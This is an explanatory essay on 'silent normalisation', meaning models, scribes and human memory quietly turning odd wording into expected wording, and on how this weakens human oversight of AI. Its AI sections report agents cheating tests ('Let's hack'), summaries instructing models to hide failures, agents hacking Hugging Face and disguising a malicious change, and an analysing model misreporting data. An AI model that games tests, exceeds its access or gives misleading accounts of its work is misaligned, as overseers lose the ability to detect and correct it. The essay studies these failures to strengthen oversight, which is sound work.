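# Silent normalisation: how language models correct unusual wording, and what that does to human oversight

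## What is silent normalisation, and why does it matter to people who oversee AI?

Silent normalisation means replacing unexpected wording with more expected wording, without marking the change, when the task was to pass the text on unchanged. Scribes did it for centuries, and people do something similar when they retell an unfamiliar story from memory. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now copy, transcribe and summarise a lot of text. Some of what they produce goes to overseers, the people responsible for checking what an AI system did and for stopping or correcting it.

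Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers overnight. Its log records that it connected to a machine named "biling-db-2", "hushed" the alerts at 02:10 and copied 9,400 gigabytes to an outside address. In the morning, another model turns the log into a report for the engineer on duty, changing "biling-db-2" to "billing-db-2", "hushed" to "pushed" and 9,400 gigabytes to 9.4. Each change is a sensible guess, because "biling" is not a word, operations staff push alerts far more often than they hush them, and 9,400 gigabytes is a lot for one night. But if the log was correct and somebody had set up a second machine under a look-alike name, the report makes a serious incident look like an ordinary night. If the log contained three typing errors instead, the report is more accurate than the log. The engineer cannot tell from the report which of these happened.

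In language processing, normalisation is usually something a person has requested, such as turning informal spelling into standard spelling. Even then a model can change too much, and *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), a benchmark for the task, counts it as "overnormalization" when a model replaces a word that the annotators had left alone. Editors already use the word "silent" for corrections that aren't marked in the text. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) publishes guidelines for digital editions, and TEI's *&lt;correction&gt;* entry lets an editor either correct silently (the default) or show each correction in markup. TEI's *Exemple* page shows the second method applied to old spelling, with the original and new forms kept side by side where the editor has modernised i, j, u and v. Even an editor who corrects silently can use the file's header to declare what kinds of correction the text has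 undergone, but the engineer's report has no such header.

### Neighbouring kinds of error

Several other things can happen to the server name on its way into the report, and they call for different remedies.

| Kind of change | What the report contains | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Silent normalisation | "billing-db-2" | The change goes towards the expected form, without a mark |
| Random slip | "biling-db-7" | The error has no preferred direction |
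| Omission | No server name | Nothing takes the place of the missing words |
| Invention | "with the duty engineer's approval" | The log has nothing that corresponds to it |
| Deception | Any of the above | The change serves to mislead the reader |
| Open correction | "biling-db-2 (perhaps billing-db-2)" | The reader sees the original and the proposal |

Copying errors are common even in strong models. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of only two symbols. Accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. The team deliberately filled the strings with repeated stretches, and attributes the failures to confusion between stretches that look alike. Unusual wording plays no part in these errors.

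The boundary between silent normalisation and invention is less clear. Agents that work for a long time run out of room for their own history, so they write a summary and continue from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined these handoff summaries for rules that the record did not support. AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries and an unsupported permission in 0.1–1.3%. In one illustration, however, the false rule came from a real entry, a rejection that the summary turned into a standing requirement for approval. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) makes a clearer distinction for text in images. A system that returns "problem" when the page plainly reads "prbolem" is silently normalising, because it overrides evidence that is improbable, whereas a system that guesses at characters it cannot see is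 only filling a gap.

Deception requires an intent to mislead, which may not be visible in the wording. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* also cites a finding by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about summaries that two of its models wrote during training. Automated checks flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. Silent normalisation requires no such intent, so a test for dishonesty can find nothing even when the record is wrong.

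Readers often want a model to correct errors openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as whether a model "follows its input or explicitly states when it does not". By this definition, a copy is faithful if it keeps an error, or if it corrects the error and marks the correction. Unmarked correction isn't always a fault either. Lee and colleagues accept that rewriting can fix genuine errors, and they worry only about legal documents, medical records, historical manuscripts and other material where the reader needs the literal text. Overseers also need the literal text of the records they use.

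### How a language model copies

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, from a single character to a whole word, and averages about four characters in English, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". Spelling also affects how a word is split, so "biling" may well reach the model in different pieces from "billing".

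At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The scores become probabilities, the software picks a token (often the most probable), adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An ordinary language model copies text the same way it generates any other text, by predicting each token from what comes before, which here includes the source. Each prediction depends on both the source and the language prior, the model's estimate of which wordings are likely in general. The two favour the same token almost everywhere, but not at "biling-db-2".

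Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how close this contest is by using the source margin, which is the score of the token in the source minus the score of its strongest rival. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens won by a wide margin. The errors clustered at the few places where the margin was near zero. When the model went wrong mid-passage, the right token had typically scored just below a "plausible-but-wrong" one.

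As *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out, training reduces the average error per token, but this does not guarantee that a long output will be exact. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, and its errors are independent, it reproduces a 10,000-token log without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

### Where a model stands between events and an overseer

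Logs are the clearest case. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agent" as a system that pursues goals autonomously, working in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It defines a "log" as any record produced when an AI system runs, including the instructions, the model's outputs, its calls to tools and their results, and data such as times and error codes. The paper calls reading all of this impractical for large collections. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluations for cheating, it judged manual review of every transcript infeasible and had language models do much of the reading. In ordinary operations, engineers use log summaries for incident reports and shift handovers, according to the review *LLM4Log* (2026). The morning report in the invented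 example is therefore a standard kind of document. The only mitigation is that the raw log may still exist, so someone with a reason to check it could do so.

Another such place is the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers or acts. A monitor is a person or another model that reads this reasoning or the model's actions to find misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger model during training on programming tasks. The stronger model often wrote down its plan to cheat the tests, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and the monitor caught far more cheating when it saw the chain of thought than when it saw the actions alone.

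The method has limits unrelated to copying. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that written reasoning need not match the computation that produced the answer, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's admission that reasoning in its GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than in earlier models. Silent normalisation would add a further loss after the reasoning is written. A monitor might read a strange phrase as the ordinary phrase it resembles, or an intermediate model might replace it with the ordinary one before a person sees it. OpenAI has suggested using such an intermediary, a separate "summarizer or sanitizer" that could prepare reasoning for display to users while the raw text stayed available for monitoring.

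Finally, overseers sometimes have only one model's account of what other models did. The evaluation organisation METR faced this problem in 2026 when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, received well over a thousand pages of analysis, and had to defer to it "to a substantial extent". They caught some errors late. One agent had missed a large amount of data, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

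METR's other complaint comes closer to normalisation. The analysing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR worried that its summaries were too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocuous description, and the analysis did not spell out that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysing model had lied outright. METR did not compare wording line by line, so it is unclear whether the model had replaced a strange fact with a more ordinary one or had merely judged badly. METR also said that it could not have covered so much material in the time it had without AI help.

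People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants missed small but consequential errors when they used a display that listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned display made participants faster and more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

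### Counting copying errors

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. One lines the transcript up with the reference text, finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "alerts hushed on biling-db-2 overnight" and the transcript is "the alerts pushed on biling-db-2". The transcript inserts "the", substitutes "pushed" for "hushed" and deletes "overnight", so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60%. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. If "pushed" were the only mistake, the word error rate would be 20%, but the character error rate would be only 1/38, or 2.6%.

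That single letter turns silenced alerts into sent ones, but both rates count it the same as a harmless misprint. The rates also don't show whether an error came from correcting the original or misreading it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) describes vision-language models, which take images as well as text, that corrected some misspellings in historical Uruguayan documents and left others. A conventional text-recognition program kept the old spelling but misread characters. The two kinds of transcript could get the same score. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark for speech transcription, has a model reformat each transcript to match the reference before scoring, so that "52" and "fifty-two" do not count as different, and warns that this may also hide a real mistake.

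A test for normalisation has to measure whether a system's errors move towards the expected wording. Lee and colleagues altered words in ordinary texts, made images of the altered pages, and counted how often a system returned the original word instead of the one on the page.

### Two rival hypotheses

The central worry is that models are most likely to change the odd passages of a record, and that these are also the passages most likely to matter. Both claims need evidence. The first is plausible given how models copy text, since an odd word is by definition one that the language prior makes unlikely. In support of the second, investigators already treat oddity as a lead. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking extreme scores and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Most oddities are innocent, but the worry requires only that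 important passages are odd more often than unimportant ones.

If both halves hold, an average error rate badly understates the harm. Suppose a log has 1,000 passages, ten of them important, and a model alters ten passages, or 1%. If the alterations fall at random across the log, the model alters 0.1 important passages on average. But if they all fall among 50 odd passages that include the ten important ones, each odd passage has a one-in-five chance of being altered. The model then alters two important passages on average, twenty times as many at the same error rate.

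There is good evidence for the opposing hypothesis that strong models now copy so well that the effect is negligible. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of English words, olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, restored 58.63% of them to their normal spelling, but Google's Gemini-3-Flash restored none. Google has since released Gemini 4. If the best systems already transcribe nonsense letter for letter, the problem may be limited to small and outdated models.

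The trend seen in copying may be reversed in summarising. Zahraei and colleagues gave models pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed or conflicted with what the models otherwise treat as true, and compared how often the summaries of each kind were faithful. In the Llama-3.1 family, the two rates differed by 7.2 percentage points for the small model and 26.1 for the large one.

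## What did human copyists do to wording they did not expect?

Since the eighteenth century, editors of ancient texts have chosen between conflicting manuscripts by assuming that copyists change odd wording first. The Greek New Testament is the best text for testing this assumption, because thousands of handwritten copies survive and several scholars have counted the mistakes in them. Far more of those mistakes made the text harder to read than made it easier. This seems to count against the assumption, but the counts don't show how often scribes altered the odd passages they met.

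### From the eye to the pen

A scribe reads a phrase in the source text, holds it in memory, says it silently, writes it down and looks back to find the place in the source. The scribe can make a mistake at any of these steps.

Scribes often lose text when they look back at the page they are copying. If a log reads "alerts hushed by admin, backup deleted by admin, port closed", a scribe might write the first "by admin", look up, find the second one and carry on from there. The copy then reads "alerts hushed by admin, port closed", and nothing in it looks wrong. Editors call such a skip homoeoteleuton if the two stretches end alike and homoeoarcton if they begin alike. If the scribe returns to a point too early in the text, they write something twice, which is called dittography. In *Disturbing Dittographies* (2024), Wallace and McGuire cite a definition under which the repetition can involve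 a single letter or several words.

Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, counted 1,712 omissions in 33 chapters and classed 606 of them (35%) as skips of this kind. Among omissions of eight words or more, the share was 74%. The lost words need not be odd, because repetition causes the skip, much as in the repetitive strings that Wen and colleagues gave to language models.

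While holding a phrase in memory, a scribe may replace a word with a synonym or change the word order. James Royse, who studied six early papyri for a 1981 dissertation and a 2008 book, thinks many changes of order began when the scribe left out a word, noticed, and put it in at the first opportunity. He endorsed this explanation in a panel discussion of the book, published on Evangelical Textual Criticism, a blog about biblical manuscripts.

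Scribes also differed in how much text they held in memory at once. *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (Head, 2004) reports that Ernest Colwell concluded in the 1960s that the scribe of the papyrus P75 copied letter by letter, the scribe of P66 by syllables, and the scribe of P45 by phrases and clauses. The errors fit this conclusion. P66 contains a lot of nonsense, whereas P45 contains little and its scribe sometimes improved the grammar or style. A scribe who remembers whole phrases keeps the sense but has more freedom to change the words. Royse was more cautious, saying that he had collected no systematic data on copying units and that guessing at a scribe's psychology is very difficult.

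When copyists dictate a text silently to themselves, they turn its spelling into sound. Several Greek vowels had come to sound alike, which made *humin* ("to you") and *hēmin* ("to us") easy to confuse. In Matthew 20:12, some labourers complain that their employer has made the latecomers "equal to us", but one manuscript has "equal to you". Wilson listed this example in *more difficult reading* (2009), an online debate among textual critics. In the last step, writing the text down, a copyist can also drop or misshape a letter.

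Familiar wording can replace the original at any point while the scribe is holding a phrase in memory. Frederic Bartlett later studied this tendency by having people retell unfamiliar stories. One form of it is harmonisation, which makes a passage more like a similar one. In Luke 11:13, the heavenly Father gives "holy spirit" to those who ask. Codex Bezae has "a good gift" instead, and another manuscript has "good gifts", both closer to Matthew's version. Colwell found that scribes harmonised to the immediate context far more often than to parallel passages in other gospels.

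Scribes also replaced rare or old words with current ones. Wallis, in *Conservatism and innovation in Anglo-Saxon scribal practice*, calls the scribe of one Old English copy of Bede's history a "translator scribe", who frequently updated the language of the source. A modern reader might regard the result as a new edition, but the page looks like any other copy.

### A well-meant correction in Mark

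Mark's gospel opens with a quotation from the Hebrew scriptures. Two fourth-century manuscripts, Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus, attribute it to "Isaiah the prophet". Most later manuscripts and the King James Bible have "in the prophets". The attribution to Isaiah is awkward because only the second verse of the quotation comes from Isaiah. The first, about a messenger who will prepare the way, resembles Exodus 23:20 and Malachi 3:1.

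"Isaiah" probably came before "in the prophets". Ehrman, in *An Error in Mark*, asks which wording a scribe would have wanted to change. "In the prophets" is correct, so scribes had no reason to change it, but a scribe who knew the scriptures had an obvious reason to change "Isaiah". The manuscript dates also support this order. According to Biblia's *Mark 1:2*, the earliest manuscripts with "in the prophets" come from the fifth century or possibly the late fourth. The one apparent exception is Irenaeus, who wrote in the second century. But the surviving Greek of his work has "Isaiah", and only a later Latin translation has "the prophets", so the translator or a copyist may have made the same correction independently.

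This is a clear example of silent normalisation, though it is less clear whether the scribe intended the change. The reader gets the same text either way, but Ehrman treats the change as a choice, whereas the nineteenth-century editor Samuel Tregelles, whose comment *Mark 1:2* reprints, wrote of "unconscious corrections".

The corrector may also have been wrong to see a mistake. Some interpreters think Mark named the most prominent of the authors he was quoting. William Lee, in a passage that Tregelles quotes, went further and argued that Malachi was building on Isaiah, so Mark deliberately credited the original author. If so, the correction removed information, just as changing the server name to "billing-db-2" would if the machine with the similar name were real.

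### The harder reading

Editors have turned the reasoning about Mark into a general rule, the harder-reading principle (*lectio difficilior potior*): when manuscripts disagree, the more difficult wording is often the older, because copyists tend to simplify. Bruce Metzger, whose commentary set out the principles behind the standard modern edition, wrote that scribes sometimes replaced an unfamiliar word with a more familiar synonym.

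The logic is easier to assess as a comparison of odds. Suppose that one reading is hard and the other easy, and that one arose from the other:

odds that the hard reading is original = [P(author wrote hard) / P(author wrote easy)] × [P(scribe turns hard into easy) / P(scribe turns easy into hard)]

The preference for the harder reading assumes that copyists were more likely to smooth a difficult wording than to create it by accident. That is a strong assumption at Mark 1:2, since no slip of eye or ear turns "the prophets" into the harder "Isaiah the prophet". At Matthew 20:12, however, changing one vowel turns "us" into "you", and the harder reading is a mistake. Editors therefore make exceptions. Maurice Robinson, replying to Wilson in the *more difficult reading* debate, distinguished difficult readings that several manuscripts share, with no sign of an accident, from those found in only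 one.

The first fraction usually favours the easy reading, because authors mostly write ordinary words, but the favoured reading can be wrong. *Logion* (2023) describes a language model that helps philologists find copying errors in Greek texts. For one suspect passage, the model suggested three replacements, with probabilities of 1.3%, 0.06% and 0.05%. The third was correct, and the relevant manuscript had it. A program that automatically inserted the most likely word would have replaced one error with another that was harder to notice.

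### Counting what single scribes did

To measure how often scribes simplified wording, we need to know what they were copying, and the originals of the New Testament books are lost. If an editor reconstructs the original by preferring harder readings, manuscripts compared with it will seem to contain simplifications. Colwell and Royse tried to avoid this circularity by counting only singular readings, which are wordings found in only one known manuscript. When all the other copies agree against one, the different wording is probably that scribe's own work, whether or not scribes tend to simplify.

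Colwell studied P45, P66 and P75, which date from around the third century, and Royse added P46, P47 and P72. In his 1981 dissertation, Royse counted 337 omissions and 130 additions. This contradicted a second old rule, that the shorter reading is usually the original. The eighteenth-century editor Johann Jakob Griesbach had defended that rule by arguing that scribes were more likely to add words than to omit them. Royse proposed preferring the longer reading instead, at least in the early period.

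Defenders of the old rule replied that Griesbach had made exceptions for short omissions and for skips between similar endings, and that most of Royse's cases fell under these exceptions. Moisés Silva and Dirk Jongkind argued along these lines. Wilson answered that the exceptions then cover most of the evidence, because 81% of the omissions in his own, larger sample of singular readings were only one or two words long. He counted 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions, and omissions outnumbered additions in every type of manuscript, though by less in the later ones. Royse conceded that a heavily qualified rule might be true, but thought it would give an editor little guidance.

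Another reply is that texts may have grown over time even if ordinary copyists shortened them. Head pointed out that singular readings by definition had no effect on later copies, so they may show how a scribe behaved without showing how the text developed. Jongkind observed that traditions tend to grow over the centuries, and Royse accepted that revisers and editors may have expanded the text. The finding that copyists tended to omit has held up well. Wilson's 2026 book, also called *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, extends the evidence to more than ten thousand likely errors and, according to a reviewer quoted by the publisher, confirms the finding.

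Omission is a different fault from normalisation, however. For the harder-reading principle Wilson took 11 of his chapters and sorted all 2,279 singular readings by their effect on the text. A reading that made no sense counted as nonsense. If it made sense, he asked whether it changed the meaning for better or worse, and then whether it made the style rougher or smoother. He also recorded which readings somebody had later corrected in the manuscript. (His category totals add up to one more than his overall total.)

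| Effect of the reading | Singular readings | Later corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nonsense | 558 | 145 (26%) |
| Harder sense | 244 | 42 (17%) |
| Rougher style | 606 | 100 (17%) |
| Neutral | 676 | 41 (6%) |
| Smoother style | 188 | 18 (10%) |
| Easier sense | 8 | 0 |

Only eight readings, 0.4%, removed a difficulty in the meaning. Wilson found similarly few improvements in earlier studies: 5 among Colwell's 1,014 singular readings, 9 among Royse's 1,125, none among Head's 77, and 4 among the 322 in Juan Hernández's work on Revelation. Wilson concluded that the harder-reading principle has no basis in how scribes behaved.

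One objection is that later copyists might have preferred the easier readings and passed them on, in which case those readings would no longer be singular. For example, "in the prophets" at Mark 1:2 spread to most manuscripts, so a study of singular readings could not count it. Wilson tried to meet this objection by checking 750 readings that occur in two or three manuscripts, and found only 4 that improved the sense. He also argued, reasonably, that if scribes were constantly making improvements, some would survive as singular readings.

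Wilson's figures do show a slight tendency towards smoother style. Correctors undid about 17% of the changes that made the style rougher but only 10% of those that made it smoother. Among readings found in two or three manuscripts, 29% of the changes in style made it smoother, compared with 24% among singular readings. These small differences could add up over many generations of copying, but Wilson's data cannot show that they did.

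### Why few improvements need not mean faithful copying

The counts have a more serious limitation for oversight. Scribes can improve a sentence only by removing a difficulty, and most sentences contain none. If a chapter has 1,000 easy places and 10 hard ones, and scribes make one in fifty easy places harder but smooth over one in ten hard places, the manuscripts will contain twenty new difficulties and one improvement. An editor should therefore distrust a hard reading found in only one manuscript, as Wilson says, but each hard place was still five times as likely to change as each easy one.

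While an editor has two versions of a text and wants to know which came first, an overseer has only one and wants to know whether an odd passage would have come through unchanged. To answer the overseer's question from manuscripts, somebody would have to count the odd passages that scribes copied correctly as well as those they changed.

Style raises a similar problem. Wilson attributes the surplus of rougher readings largely to omission, since dropping a pronoun or conjunction makes a sentence more abrupt. Such omissions don't show what a scribe would do with a word he had never seen.

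The influence of expectation may be clearer in harmonisation, where a change brings the wording closer to familiar or nearby wording. In passages with parallels, Wilson counted 204 such changes and 411 that took the wording further away, or 301 without skips and accidental repetitions. He reads this as evidence that scribes did not tend to harmonise. But a random slip is far more likely to lead away from a parallel than towards it, so 204 harmonisations would be surprisingly many if the mistakes were random. Wilson himself takes the harmonisations as signs that scribes were on "auto-pilot", their minds drifting to another part of the story or another book.

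### Copies whose source survives

According to Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*, Royse had to reconstruct what each scribe was probably copying from, and a singular reading may have come from a source that no longer exists. A few manuscripts avoid this problem because their source also survives. Farnes (2018), in *Scribal Habits in Selected New Testament Manuscripts, Including those with Surviving Exemplars*, compared several such copies with their sources word for word. He also tested Royse's method on them and found that its accuracy ranged from 40% to 93%, so the counts of singular readings are less precise than their decimal places imply.

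One of Farnes's sources was Codex Claromontanus, a fifth-century copy of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin. Scribes copied it in the ninth century and again in the tenth. In the Greek, they neither added nor omitted words, although they misspelled some and occasionally wrote words that do not exist. In the Latin, the same scribes omitted words and replaced many others, but wrote very little nonsense. Most of their changes replaced the codex's Old Latin wording with that of the Vulgate, the Latin Bible they knew.

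This case is the most informative for studying normalisation because the same scribes copied Latin and Greek in the same book, and only their command of the two languages differed. Farnes infers that they knew Latin much better than Greek. They changed the text towards what they expected where their expectations were strong, but where they had few, they copied what they saw and made mistakes that any competent reader of Greek could spot. One of the two scribes of the ninth-century copy seems to have known enough Greek to pronounce it, and made many spelling errors as a result. The other made only one such error and was the more accurate copyist overall.

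The scribes may not have been disobeying anyone. Farnes calls the changes to the Latin intentional, and he suspects that a patron gave instructions for the ninth-century copy, because its two scribes usually followed the same earlier corrector and both ignored corrections in the margins. If the patron wanted the Vulgate wording, updating the Latin was part of the scribes' job. Several specialists he cites believe that readers, not copyists, made most of the deliberate changes to the New Testament. A reader could write "the prophets" next to Mark's "Isaiah", and the next scribe could copy the correction in good faith.

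Professional copying could also be very accurate. In the sixteenth century Camillus Venetus copied a manuscript of John's gospel for a Spanish cardinal. In more than 4,000 words he added one word and omitted seven, and his overall rate was 2.22 variants per thousand words. David Parker's earlier study of a Vulgate manuscript whose source survives found about ten per thousand. In *Simply Come Copying* (2019), Farnes concluded that the scribes did their best to copy exactly.

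Experiments can go further because the researcher chooses the source. For *Phylogenetics of Artificial Manuscripts* (2004), Matthew Spencer and colleagues had volunteers copy a known text and fixed in advance who would copy from whom. They wanted to see whether programs that biologists use for evolutionary trees could recover the family tree of the copies. The same design could test normalisation if researchers planted rare words in the text and compared how many of them survived with how many ordinary words did. Lee and colleagues' altered page images allow a similar test of machines.

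### Where the comparison with models holds

Some causes of scribal error, such as tiredness, haste and faded ink, have no real counterpart in a language model. Belief occasionally played a part too. Royse found three readings in P72 that seem to reflect the scribe's conviction that Christ was fully God, but nothing similar in the other five papyri he studied. Whoever paid for a manuscript could decide what counted as a good copy. A developer's training and a user's instructions may affect a model in a comparable way, though not through payment.

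A scribe also has to remember each phrase while looking away from the source to write it, whereas a language model normally has the whole source text in its input as it produces each token. This should make exact copying easier for a model than for the scribe of P45, so one cannot simply apply scribal error rates to models.

Copyists and language models are most alike in how their prior knowledge influences what they write. A language model is familiar with almost every kind of text it receives, so it resembles the Claromontanus scribes when they copied Latin more than when they copied Greek. If its language prior overrides the source, the likely result is a sensible word in the wrong place. Wilson's table shows that correctors were best at catching nonsense. Some traditions took special care to preserve odd but correct wording, as the Masoretes did for the Hebrew Bible with their counts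 and marginal notes. But an ordinary proofreader who sees only the copy has no reason to question a word that fits.

Editors also benefit from variety among scribes, an advantage that overseers may lack. The only habit Farnes found in all the scribes was that none added more words than they lost. "Isaiah" survived at Mark 1:2 because enough of them copied it unchanged. An organisation that runs all its records through one model cannot count on such variety, since a second copy from the same model may well have errors in the same places as the first.

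## How does human memory change unfamiliar material?

Scribes had to remember a phrase for only a few seconds, but Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, asked people to remember a whole story for minutes, weeks and occasionally years. They gradually made its strange parts more familiar. He concluded that people reconstruct what they remember, keeping a general impression and a few details and rebuilding the rest from what they expect. Later experiments largely support him, but also show that people often remember an odd detail better than an ordinary one.

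### "The War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett began his experiments in 1913 and described them in his 1932 book *Remembering*. According to Wagoner, in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, he originally wanted to know how stories and images change when one culture adopts them from another. He therefore chose a Native American story that educated people in Cambridge would find puzzling.

In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One refuses and the other goes. During the fighting he hears the warriors say that he is wounded, though he feels nothing, and he decides that they are ghosts. He returns home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

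The story had lost some of its strangeness before any participant saw it. The anthropologist Franz Boas, who recorded it from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, smoothed the English translation. Bartlett then made his own cuts, removing a phrase about blood coming out of the man's anus.

Participants read the story twice, then wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later and again at increasingly long intervals. The biggest changes came in the first attempt, which set the pattern for the later ones. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", and by the second attempt more than half of the participants had changed "canoes" to "boats". The place names Egulac and Kalama changed and then disappeared. Many also left out one young man's excuse that he had no arrows.

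Some of these changes started as conscious interpretations. One participant could not see how a man could be wounded and feel nothing, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and found the story easier to follow. Often a participant first mentioned such an interpretation only in comments to Bartlett, then used it in place of the original detail in a later version. Participants made other changes, such as replacing seal hunting with fishing, without noticing. Someone reading only the written version could not tell which changes had started as conscious interpretations.

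The page *War of the Ghosts* reprints part of a version that one participant wrote after 20 hours. In this version, the canoe has become a boat, Kalama has become "Kaloma", and one man stays behind "on the ground of family ties", a phrase that sounds more like Cambridge English than the original story. The complaint about arrows remains, but the other young man makes it. The strangest detail, something black that comes out of the dying man's mouth, also remains.

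Bartlett also had people work in chains, each reading only the version the previous person had written. In one chain, the third person wrote that a great black thing flew out of the man's mouth. In the fourth version his soul "fled black from his mouth", and in the fifth his soul passed out with no mention of a colour. By the ninth version he simply died. No change was large, and each made sense to someone who had seen only the previous version. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings.

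### Misremembering or guessing?

Bartlett put little stress on accuracy because he wanted his experiments to resemble everyday life. He liked to use friends as participants, published selected examples rather than averages, and told readers to expect "no statistics whatever". The memory researcher Henry Roediger complained that Bartlett's book contained no true experiment, since Bartlett never varied one condition while keeping the others constant. Bartlett's participants may have known that they had forgotten parts of the story and made something up to fill the gaps.

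Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson tested this possibility in 1967. They asked people to write down only what they were sure they remembered, "fact for fact", immediately after hearing the story. People made few errors, and the more conscientious ones made fewer. Gauld and Stephenson concluded that the errors came mainly from the pressure to produce something complete and coherent. In an unpublished reply, Bartlett said he had never thought exact recall impossible, only that it needed "special constricting conditions".

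As Wagoner points out, Gauld and Stephenson counted only extreme departures from the story as errors. They ignored omissions, wrong place names, and substitutions such as "boats" for "canoes". Their low error count is therefore weak evidence about silent normalisation, which often consists of such substitutions. They also tested people immediately, while the wording was still fresh.

In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger (1999) tested people after 15 minutes and again after a week, then tested as many as they could still reach after six months. They gave some participants strict instructions and others loose ones. The researchers sorted each part of the story as accurate, missing, slightly distorted (with the meaning intact) or seriously distorted.

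Wagoner reports that the instructions seemed to make a difference at the first test but none a week later. Both groups remembered less over time, and a growing share of what they did remember was seriously distorted. A chart of the results in Van Selst's lecture slides *Memory Distortions* (2013) shows accurate recall below 25% at all three tests. Strict instructions may stop people from guessing while they still remember the wording, but can't restore wording they have forgotten.

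The timing of the tests also matters. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, concluded that the interval between tests was the main reason some researchers had found that recall declined with repetition and others that it improved. When the intervals were short, people's recall of "The War of the Ghosts" and other prose improved from one test to the next, with very few errors. However, Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, had students listen to the same story and found that sleep and practice at recalling it each strengthened their memory of the story but also distorted it.

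The story is difficult both because it is unfamiliar and because it leaves out many links between events. In 1959 I. H. Paul wrote a version that supplied these links, and people remembered it more accurately than the original. They did better still with a story about secretaries, which had familiar characters and events. A log may have both problems, because it records unusual events without explaining how they are connected.

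### Meaning lasts longer than wording

People quickly forget even ordinary wording. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages, stopped some time after a key sentence, and asked whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. One of the original sentences was "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." One test version changed the meaning by making Galileo the sender, and another changed only the wording: "He sent Galileo, the great Italian scientist, a letter about it."

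When tested immediately, people noticed changes of both meaning and wording. After another 80 syllables of the passage, or about half a minute, they still noticed most changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of wording. One explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people store the exact words and the gist separately, and that the memory of the words fades faster. Psychologists also describe the rebuilding of a memory as Bayesian, meaning that people weigh faint evidence against what they already expect.

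The gist is often enough to create a memory of something that never happened. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived a word-list experiment that James Deese published in 1959. A list might contain "bed", "rest", "awake" and other words related to "sleep", but not "sleep" itself. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and, after each list, wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they heard. They also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. In a second experiment with more lists, the figure for missing words was 55%.

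The students wrongly recalled words other than the missing one for only 14% of the lists, so they were not guessing wildly. They then took a recognition test.

| Word in the recognition test | Judged to have been on a list | Judged so with certainty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heard earlier | 86% | 75% |
| Missing but strongly related | 84% | 58% |
| Unrelated | 2% | Close to 0% |

Asking people whether they are sure would therefore have caught only some of the false memories. Deese had also found that the errors were predictable. The more readily a list's words made other people think of the missing word, the more often participants falsely recalled it, with a correlation of 0.87.

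False memories of this kind can also outlast true ones. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) describe studies in which people recalled fewer of the real words over time, while recall of the missing word stayed high or even rose. *Bartlett revisited* compared repeated recall of such lists by one person with recall passed along a chain of people. The number of real words recalled held steady with one person but fell sharply along the chain, while the false words persisted.

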